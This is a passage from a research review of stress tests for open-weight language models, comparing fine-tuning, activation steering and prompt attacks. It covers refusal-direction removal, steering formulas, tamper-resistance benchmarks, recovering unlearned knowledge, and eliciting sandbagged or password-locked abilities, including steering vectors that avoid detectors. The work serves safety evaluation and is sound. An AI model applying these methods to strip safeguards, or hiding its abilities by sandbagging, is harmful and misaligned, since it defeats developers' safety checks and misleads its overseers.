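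The discrepancy matters more when reusing the method as a stress test. An evaluator who copied the budget in the main text might apply much less stress than the original researchers sometimes did, and so get a lower limit. Because there is no safe way to convert between budgets, it is sensible to copy the larger one.

The reported run counts don't yield an acceleration factor either. The paper's table lists 1 to 16 forward runs of the model for fine-tuning, and as many backward runs to compute gradients. The best-known gradient-guided token search took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward runs. The resulting ratio, in the hundreds or thousands, is unreliable because 50-step fine-tuning does not fit the stated range and each run in fine-tuning processes a whole batch of passages. Che and colleagues caution that the number of runs does not correspond neatly to the amount of computation. Most importantly,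 the effort can't be compared at a common score, because prompts never came close to the fine-tuning result on most of these models.

### Newer and more varied models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also worked on, extended the internal-attack half of the comparison to 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including refusal versions of RR and TAR. The researchers ran nine tampering attacks and searched 40 settings for each attack on each model, which should leave a smaller search gap than a few fixed settings would.

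Hossain and colleagues also guarded against a kind of over-prediction. Heavy fine-tuning can leave a model willing to answer anything but too damaged to answer well, so they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, some models looked dangerous on the compliance measure but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful.

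The worst attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, so the vulnerability to tampering that Che and colleagues found is clearly not limited to one Llama model. However, because the worst-case scores all fall in this narrow range, they are less useful for comparing models. Hossain and colleagues also report the average over malicious attacks, partly to reflect how much searching an attacker might need to do, and the average is more likely to separate a fairly robust model from a fragile one.

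Two of their findings suggest that results from one setting may not carry over to another. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seemed to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3, so a relationship fitted to Llama models alone may mislead for other families. Also, when tampering raised a model's StrongREJECT score, the increase correlated only loosely with increases on three other safety tests, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.71. This resembles the weak transfer between the two biology tests, except that here the attack stayed the same.

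*TamperBench* does not compare its attacks with prompt attacks, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would still be an upper limit for these models. Testing this would require strong, adaptive prompt attacks on the same models, with multi-turn conversations allowed and the same grader for both kinds of attack. Che and colleagues have published 64 of the unlearned models from the original experiment, with full results for each, so anyone with a better prompt attack can try it on the models where the limit held.

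## Experiments that vary the strength of an activation attack

Engineers who want to make a forecast from an overstress test run it at several stress levels. Steering suits this approach because a single number sets the size of the change. But the curves researchers have measured so far don't share one simple shape. As steering gets stronger, compliance with harmful requests may rise gradually, jump suddenly, level off, or disappear because the model no longer writes sensible text.

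### Strength as a stress level

In symbols, steering replaces the activations *h* at a chosen layer with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is the steering vector and *α* is the strength. A strength of 0 leaves the model alone, and a negative strength pushes it the opposite way. If *v* is the plain difference between the average activations of two groups of prompts, a strength of 1 adds that difference once. But researchers often rescale their vectors, and they apply them at different layers and tokens, so a strength of 3 in one experiment may be far gentler than a 3 in another.

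The steering vector for refusal (the harmful average minus the harmless one) is known as the refusal direction, after *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. According to Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, adding it made various models refuse, and removing it had the opposite effect. Removal means measuring how far the activations *x* extend along the direction and subtracting exactly that much:

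*x′* = *x* − (*r* · *x*) *r*

where *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. This kind of attack has no strength to vary, so response curves come from adding vectors.

### Five points on a curve

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, measured one such curve on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They computed a compliance vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added it about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. They gave the model 100 harmful requests in plain words. The model complied with 1 percent of them without steering, 2 percent at strength 4, 4 percent at strength 8, and 13 percent at strength 16.

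Suppose an evaluator had stopped there and wanted to know the rate at strength 32. Several reasonable rules, each fitted to these points, give very different answers:

| Rule | Forecast at strength 32 |
|---|---|
| Compliance has already levelled off | 13% |
| Straight line | 24% |
| Power law (leaving out strength 0) | 31% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 69% |
| Constant percentage growth | 174% |

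The last forecast is impossible. The log-odds rule fitted the four measurements best, but its forecast for strength 32 was 50 percentage points too high. The log-odds of a rate *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), a scale that keeps forecasts between 0 and 100 percent. A straight line on that scale passes within half a percentage point of all four measurements. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested strength 32, the model complied with 19 percent of the requests.

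Sampling error can't explain a miss of that size. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 19 percent is consistent with a true rate of 12 to 28 percent. Sampling error does make the rest of the curve uncertain, since a measured rate of 13 percent is consistent with a true rate of 7 to 21 percent, and the true rate may not have risen at all between strengths 16 and 32.

Even with a better formula, evaluators would not know which steering strength corresponds to a clever prompt. Engineers who test a part at 125°C know that customers will use it at 55°C, so they can extrapolate to that temperature. Strength 0 can't serve as the equivalent point for evaluators, because it is the unaltered model answering a plain request, which they can measure directly. To forecast what prompts will achieve, they need to know how much steering has the same effect as a given prompt.

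### An exchange rate between steering and prompting

The nearest thing to a measured exchange rate comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say things typical of a certain persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. They pushed it towards the persona in two ways at once, by steering and by filling the prompt with up to 128 example answers. The effects added up in log-odds, roughly as

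log-odds = *c* + *am* + *bN*^*k*

where *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples, and *c* reflects the model's initial inclination. The exponent *k* is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted the formula with some steering strengths left out, and its predictions for those had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour.

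Even if the formula is exactly right, the exchange rate between steering strength and examples isn't constant. With invented values of *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, steering at strength 1 is worth 4 examples, strength 2 is worth 16, and strength 4 is worth 64. An evaluator who measured the rate at strength 1 and assumed it was constant would expect 16 examples to match strength 4. The rate may also differ between models, because the constants are fitted separately for each one.

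Bigelow and colleagues measured answers to questions about personality, which are very different from detailed help with a crime. They also tested their formula mostly at strengths between those it had been fitted to. On the harmful requests that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used, a straight line in log-odds worked well up to strength 16 but failed badly above it.

### Why stronger steering can do less harm

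*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains why such curves bend, using a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Steering at strength *α* multiplies the probability of each possible next token by *e*^(*αM*), where *M* measures how much the steering vector favours that token. The model then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As *α* increases, a token gains probability as long as its *M* is above the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps rising as the favoured tokens become more likely.

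An invented example with three tokens shows the effect:

| Strength | "Sorry" (*M* = 0) | "Sure" (*M* = 1) | Stray token (*M* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% |

At strength 3, the model usually starts to comply. At strength 6, it mostly produces a token it would almost never have chosen without the attack, and the reply is likely to be nonsense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a single peak and then declines, while the probability of the few with the highest *M* keeps rising. They found the predicted patterns in eleven language models. But the theory covers only the next token and assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept.

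In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured a curve of this shape for whole replies. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a kind of training known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They then steered the original model with the average difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and its own. Of the replies to 313 harmful requests, 0.3 percent were both harmful and coherent at strength 1, 8.6 percent at 2, 37.4 percent at 2.5, 12.8 percent at 3, and zero at 5.

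At strength 5, the model had mostly stopped writing coherent replies rather than become safer. All 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. The incoherent replies included repeated formatting marks and nearly empty text. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent replies (63 percent) were harmful. An evaluator who had tried only whole-number strengths would have reported a worst-case harmful rate of 12.8 percent (40 of 313 replies), about a third of the highest rate that Cao and colleagues found.

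Incoherence of this kind is an extraneous failure mode, since no ordinary user's prompt adds a huge vector to the activations. A garbled reply also can't show whether the model would have helped. One option is to count only the coherent replies, much as engineers treat a part that failed in a way they aren't studying as removed from the test. This gives an unbiased estimate only if gibberish replaces harmful replies and refusals equally often, but a short refusal may well stay coherent under steering more often than a page of instructions.

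The strength at which text breaks down varies with the set-up. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that 55 percent of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers to factual questions were incoherent at strength 32. This casts some doubt on the 19 percent compliance rate at that strength, because they matched phrases to classify replies to harmful requests as compliant or refusing. If 55 percent of those replies had also been incoherent and had counted as compliance, the rate would have been at least 55 percent. So either the compliance vector disrupted the model less than the vectors in the factual test did, or many incoherent replies counted as refusals, which would partly explain why the curve levelled off.

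Prompts usually damage the text much less than steering does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), attack success rose consistently with steering strength in three models, possibly because the tested strengths stopped short of the peak. An evaluator therefore needs to test past the point where coherence fails, and to report the highest rate of coherent harmful replies along with the strength that produced it.

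### Small changes of direction

Two vectors of nearly the same length and direction can have opposite effects, so an attack's strength alone doesn't determine what it does. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, built vectors meant to make models refuse more. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the standard vector instead cut refusals of harmful requests from 78 percent to between 36 and 44 percent, depending on the layer. The researchers then removed the part of the vector that lay along the directions to which the model's output was most sensitive. The corrected vector raised refusals to between 88 and 98 percent. It typically differed from the original by no more than 13 degrees in direction and 3 percent in length.

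On its own, at strength 5, the part they removed also made 70 to 100 percent of the replies in the refusal test incoherent. This suggests that a slight change in how the attack is set up can change how the model fails.

Vectors with no obvious connection to safety can also change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. They gave the models 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

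In the five larger models, the change in attack success depended closely on how far each vector pointed along the refusal direction, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 under one of the templates. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the attack work better. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no clear relationship. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from the vectors, the effects in the larger models shrank by only 15 to 25 percent on average, so the refusal direction accounts for a minority of the harm even though it predicts well which vectors are dangerous. They suggest that refusal occupies several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

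### Harmless steering and stronger prompts

A developer may steer a model for benign reasons, such as to stop it refusing innocent questions. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety. They computed one vector from 100 harmless instructions to make models more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON, a machine-readable format. They gave three older open models 400 harmful requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on plain requests from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0 to 11.5 percent.

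Both vectors also helped an automated attack that rewrites prompts over several rounds. Its success rate on Llama 2 rose from 77 percent without steering to 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. Two other prompt attacks also succeeded more often against the steered model, but Xiong and colleagues ran them on only 50 requests. One rose from 10 to 20 percent, a difference of five requests.

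In the JSON results, steering alone got 11.5 percent, well below the 77 percent that prompts alone got. Nobody designed the JSON vector as an attack, so this doesn't show that the best steering would fall short. But it does show that an evaluator who steers a model and tries only plain requests can underestimate what prompts can do.

Some evidence suggests that steering and jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's word choices most in the first few tokens of the reply, where the model usually either refuses or begins to comply. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts move the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Steering a model to refuse less moves activations in a similar direction, so a steered model can look safe on plain harmful requests and still be much easier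 to jailbreak.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) finds a similar link without steering. The study gave Llama 2 13B different personas and attacked each with prompts. How far a persona's activations lay along the refusal direction correlated with the attack's success, with coefficients between 0.95 and 0.98. The reported p-values imply that these correlations were calculated from only five personas. The study also compares one model only with itself, so it provides little evidence about which of two different models is safer.

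### Ranking models by how they respond

Cao and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning on six models. They fine-tuned each model on the insecure code and separately steered the original version with the resulting vector at strength 3. The table gives the share of the 313 requests that produced harmful, coherent replies.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
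| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering did more harm than fine-tuning in every case, but the two methods' rankings of the models only partly agree. Llama was the safest of the six after fine-tuning and the third most harmful under steering. The rank correlation is 0.66 here and 0.89 on a second set of 300 harmful requests, but both figures are imprecise because there are only six models. The steering rates are also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-27B at the same strength and layers, the paper reports 23.3 percent in this comparison and 33.6 percent in a separate study of layers, and does not explain the difference.

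A control experiment gave the opposite result. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, it gave harmful replies to 9.9 percent of the first set of requests and 15 percent of the second. Steering with the vector from that model produced no harmful replies, and nearly all the replies were coherent. The vector, which is the average change in activations, had evidently lost whatever made the fine-tuned model less safe, so a steering test built this way would have missed the problem.

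For closed models, evaluators need to know whether models that resist steering also resist prompt attacks. No published study seems to have ranked a varied group of models under both steering and strong prompt attacks. Li and colleagues used steering and prompt attacks on the same six models, but they studied how steering changes the success of two simple prompt templates, not whether one kind of attack predicts the other. Che and colleagues found correlations between an activation attack and prompt attacks, but these came from unlearned versions of a single Llama model. A proper ranking would require testing each model at a range of steering strengths, since the same strength may be close to the most effective one for one model and well past it for another.

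### Training against the test

Any ranking would lose much of its value if developers trained their models to resist the test. Latent adversarial training comes close to doing this, since it attacks a model's activations while training it to behave well. Abbas and colleagues studied its effect on refusal in three versions of Llama 2 7B: Meta's original, one trained against shifts in its embeddings, and one trained against shifts in its activations at the fourth layer.

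The activation training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many, which would make it harder to remove. Two directions accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests in the activation-trained model, compared with about 54 percent in the original model and 49 percent in the embedding-trained one.

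The researchers then removed the refusal direction and gave each model 520 harmful requests. With a direction computed from its own activations, the activation-trained model still refused 16.9 percent of them, the original model 20.4 percent, and the embedding-trained model 38.1 percent. The gap between the first two figures is within the margin of error, so activation training had no clear benefit against this attack. The activation-trained model held up somewhat better against directions taken from the other models. An evaluator who reused an old direction, rather than computing a new one from the trained model, might therefore have wrongly concluded that the training helped. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether it helped against prompt-based attacks.

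A model can also improve greatly on the test and only slightly in use. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, steering and prompts both succeed on 40, steering alone on another 20, and prompts alone on another 10. Steering therefore succeeds on 60 percent and prompts on 50 percent, so the steering result is a valid upper limit on how often prompts succeed. The developer then trains the model against steering, which blocks the 20 requests that only steering could unlock and blocks both attacks on 10 of the shared ones. Steering's success rate falls by half to 30 percent, while that of prompts falls only to 40 percent. The training has made the model a little safer, but the steering result now understates the danger from prompts.

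This happens because training rewards any change that improves the test score, and the easiest change may help only on that test. Similarly, a manufacturer could tune a part to survive the oven when the part's main weakness in service is vibration. Evaluators can protect the test by keeping some attacks out of training, computing new vectors from the finished model, and checking that resistance to prompts has also improved.

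A model that can tell when it is being steered could in principle behave differently then, which would make the results a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report when someone had steered them. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 percent of vectors for concepts absent from its training, up from 7.9 percent before the training, and raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts. Detection didn't help it resist steering. The trained version complied with more harmful requests than the original at every steering strength, and it complied with 23 percent even when nobody steered it. The detectors missed nearly all vectors that pointed in directions very different from the ones in training, so evaluators could use such vectors to avoid detection.

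## What fine-tuning attacks reveal, add and miss

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on biology papers, and its score on a test of dangerous biology rises from 25 to 60 percent. The fine-tuning may have brought out knowledge the model already contained, which a clever prompt might also bring out. Or the papers may have added that knowledge, in which case the new score overstates what users of a closed model could get. If the score stays at 25 percent, the model may lack the knowledge, or the attack may have missed knowledge that someone else will find.

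A real fine-tuning attack can both reveal abilities a model already has and teach it new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that adds to what the model can do, and argues that no standard training method always does only one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of the difference. But the most direct evidence comes from models in which researchers planted the hidden abilities themselves.

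### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried different methods of restoring full performance without the password, to see how much each method failed to recover. Most of their models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

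For programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. On a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, the models never regained the level they reached with the password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from an older model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their own ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Evaluators of advanced models may have no better source of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

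An evaluator who can't demonstrate a task may still recognise a correct answer. Reinforcement learning uses this by letting the model try many times and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. It recovered nothing from a model trained to produce random tokens when the password was absent.

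Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked worked much less well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify those two. Fine-tuning on one correct answer from an affected test restored full performance in both. Fine-tuning on tests where the models weren't underperforming did not, and neither did training them not to refuse. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless biology before testing it on dangerous biology could therefore miss hidden abilities.

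Some of the honest models also improved, and the second team classified only two of the five correctly. One example can hardly teach a model a subject, so the honest models' gains probably came from something simpler, such as a better grasp of what the test required. Such gains don't invalidate an upper limit, but they mean that a jump in score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

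Activation attacks can do as well as fine-tuning on such models if they take the right form. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, had found that fine-tuning brings out planted abilities and that adding a steering vector does not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, moved the activations to a fixed position instead of pushing them by a fixed amount:

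*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v* + *tv*

Here *v* is a vector of length 1 that separates the locked state from the unlocked one, and *t* is the average position of the unlocked state along it. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the change recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between locked and unlocked performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. On three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent.

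Le and colleagues also found why weaker changes fail. In one model, the locked state was at −28 along the direction and the unlocked state at 68. Accuracy stayed low as they moved the activations away from −28, then climbed steeply around 31. Setting the position to zero, which is how researchers usually remove the refusal direction, recovered only 26 percent of the gap. An evaluator who tried only that would have found little sign of the hidden ability.

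The recovery rates are probably higher than evaluators would get with a naturally hidden ability. Le and colleagues found the direction and the target for the password-locked models by comparing activations with and without the password, and an outside evaluator wouldn't have the password. A direction that worked for one way of hiding an ability failed for others. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their training made the hidden skill unusually prominent in the model. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

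### Telling hidden knowledge from new lessons

With ordinary unlearning, evaluators don't know in advance whether the model still has the knowledge. If they fine-tune it on the facts it was supposed to forget, a good score on those facts is weak evidence that the knowledge remained, because the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by training on some facts and testing on others.

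Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A method has removed the answer only if the weights it leaves behind would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the other year been correct. In symbols,

I(U(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the correct answer, *θ* stands for the original weights, U(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how far knowing one quantity helps to predict another.

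Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. The developer makes the model unlearn a large set of facts, which the evaluator splits at random. The attacker fine-tunes the model on 628 of them and tests it on another 157. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing the year of one battle, for example, doesn't help the model guess the year of an unrelated treaty. If the model improves on the 157 facts, the fine-tuning must have undone a general suppression of such answers, because it could not have taught them.

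Deeb and Roger measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy of the original model after the same training)

The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with settings that removed little of the model's other knowledge. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method. These facts included dates of 20th-century events, general knowledge, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

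The ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone scores 25 percent on four-way questions. If the original model gets 65 percent and the unlearned one gets 57 after the attack, the recovery rate is 88 percent. If only points above the guessing level count, the attack has recovered 32 out of 40, or 80 percent. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

As a control, Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for fictional people. A model not previously trained on them scored at most 31.2 percent on the test birthdays after training on the rest, not far above guessing. When they taught a model all the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35 percent for two of the three methods. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run seem easier to remove than facts from the original training, so testing an unlearning method on freshly taught facts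 can make it look much better than it is.

The attack might fail if a model hid each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model a set of birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then had it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and the attack brought it back to 83 percent. They still think that facts hidden in different parts of a model could escape the attack. Their method also can't test skills such as programming, because practice on one part of a skill helps with the rest.

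Later work, including *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), has adopted the test as its standard attack. The results also indicate that most of what Che and colleagues recovered by fine-tuning was probably still in the model after unlearning, since they used the same Llama model and one of the same unlearning methods.

A fact can be in a model's weights and still be hard to extract with a prompt. *REBEL* (2026) compared two unlearning methods on WMDP. Models treated with either method relearned the material at a similar pace, but adaptive prompts succeeded 60 percent of the time against the first and 33 percent against the second. On a set of facts about invented writers, where the two methods had similar scores on standard tests of forgetting, the prompts succeeded 36 percent of the time against the first and 60 percent against the second. Fine-tuning can therefore show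 that knowledge survives without showing which of two models is easier to extract it from with prompts.

### Models that never read the material

For real biology, the best control would be a model that had never been trained on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made several by filtering the text used in pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

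Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. The same training quickly undid representation rerouting, the method with the highest unlearning score in the study by Che and colleagues. Le and colleagues could not defeat rerouting by setting activations, because the model redirects them again at every step. Even harmless fine-tuning can evidently recover knowledge that a carefully aimed activation attack misses.

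O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added afterwards. The attacks by Che and colleagues used about 50 steps or fewer, so they could teach the models little.

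The comparison is rough, because the filtered models were weak and a stronger one might learn faster. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models also resist adversarial fine-tuning when individual tokens, rather than whole documents, are removed from their training data, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, up to about 7 billion parameters. But it says much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

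For a closed model, the evaluator wants an attack long enough to reveal the capabilities the model already has but too short to teach it much. Running the same attack on a filtered model would show roughly how long it can run before it starts teaching. The distinction between revealing and teaching matters much less with open weights, because a user can also run the long attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data is the bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost more than $200,000 to make.

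Developers may also be able to make it slower to teach a model an unwanted subject. *DETER* (2026) adds a training signal during pretraining that discourages the model from learning the subject, in this case medicine. Combined with document filtering, the signal made medicine harder to acquire through later fine-tuning, and it harmed the model's other abilities less than it did without filtering. The reported comparison used a very small model, with 113 million parameters.

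A higher test score doesn't always mean that a model knows more biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, 21 points above guessing. An attack that taught a model this trick could raise its score that much without teaching it any biology, so they also tested their models with the answer choices hidden. An attack on activations worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions but failed when the choices were hidden, which suggests that it had taught them test-taking tricks rather than biology.

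The longest-answer trick alone can't explain most of the scores that Che and colleagues reached with internal attacks, which were well above 46 percent.

A fine-tuning test can also underestimate what prompts achieve, as filtered models show. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about dangerous biology well. Greenblatt and colleagues would not count this as a hidden capability, since a model doesn't know French just because someone hands it a French dictionary. But a malicious user can paste in a paper or let the model search for one. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the paper could read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This is less reassuring when the hard part is understanding and combining many papers.

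Representation rerouting did stop models from using such passages. But no model in the study, whatever its defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

### Defences that failed when others retuned the attack

A poorly tuned attack can also miss an ability. Two defences introduced in 2024 seemed to withstand fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested its defence, TAR, against 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long, and called it the first method to prove robust under such rigorous testing. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. That paper reported that its results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run.

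In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran published attacks on both defences. They ran three of the attacks on TAR five times each, with different seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of them left the model's WMDP-Bio score near chance and that the third raised it to about 45 percent. In the reruns, the highest score for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the model's score before unlearning.

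The developers' figures fell within the range of the reruns, so their result was real but came from a run that went poorly for the attacker. An upper limit has to cover the attacker's best run. If an attack works one time in three, a single run will fail 67 percent of the time, and five runs will all fail 13 percent of the time.

Qi and colleagues made their attacks more reliable by switching to a widely used training program and slightly changing the settings. They traced part of TAR's apparent strength to a burst of very large updates early in fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model before fine-tuning could recover anything. When they avoided the burst, the attack succeeded consistently, so the earlier failures in such cases were mainly due to the defence disrupting the test.

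One of TAR's failures involved no tampering. The first released version scored about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio in the standard question format. When Qi and colleagues used the model's normal chat format and had people or another model identify the answers in its responses, the score rose above 45 percent. A second version fixed this, but it often responded to harmless biology questions with nonsense.

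Because of reversals like these, Hossain and colleagues searched many settings for each attack in *TamperBench*. They applied seven published defences to three 8-billion-parameter models and attacked all 21 versions. On the two models already trained as assistants, four of the defences changed average compliance under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. TAR lowered average compliance from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

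The defences did better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack and tuned the defences against it. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster then cut compliance from 0.56 to 0.07. But under the full-strength attack, compliance still reached 0.82 or higher with every defence in this comparison, tuned or untuned. An evaluator who ran only the weak attack on the Booster model would have reported that it was very safe and underestimated its compliance under the full-strength attack by at least 0.75.

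The most effective attack in the main comparison of 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that contain a jailbreak. It scored highest on 14 of the models, but its average of 0.84 was barely above the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Larger models were no safer in the few trials that Hossain and colleagues ran. The same kind of attack scored 0.93 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.83 on the 8-billion version.

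Even a perfectly configured fine-tuning attack can miss a simpler weakness. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested defences built to survive fine-tuning against two alternatives that take little compute: removing the refusal direction and writing the start of the model's reply. Attack success rose from under 10 percent to between 16 and 97 percent, depending on the defence and the test.

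According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Abilities lost in the attack

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests more often but also make it less capable, so *TamperBench* counts only attacks that leave most of the model's general ability intact. When Hossain and colleagues chose attack settings only to maximize compliance, Qwen3-8B's score on their test of general ability fell from 59 to 18 percent.

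A compliance score then over-predicts real danger, while a test of hard tasks can under-predict it. An invented model illustrates this:

| Attack | Requests the model complies with | Correct answers among those | Harmful tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless fine-tuning | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| A good prompt | 60% | 55% | 33% |

Judged by compliance, fine-tuning gives a generous upper limit. Judged by tasks solved, it falls 14 points short of what the prompt achieves.

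Prompt attacks can damage performance too, and some older ones damaged it severely. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) trained models to refuse harmless problems with easily checked answers, such as school mathematics, and then attacked the models. One automated prompt attack cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 91 percent, while fine-tuning largely preserved it. How often an attack got an answer had no apparent connection with how much it reduced accuracy.

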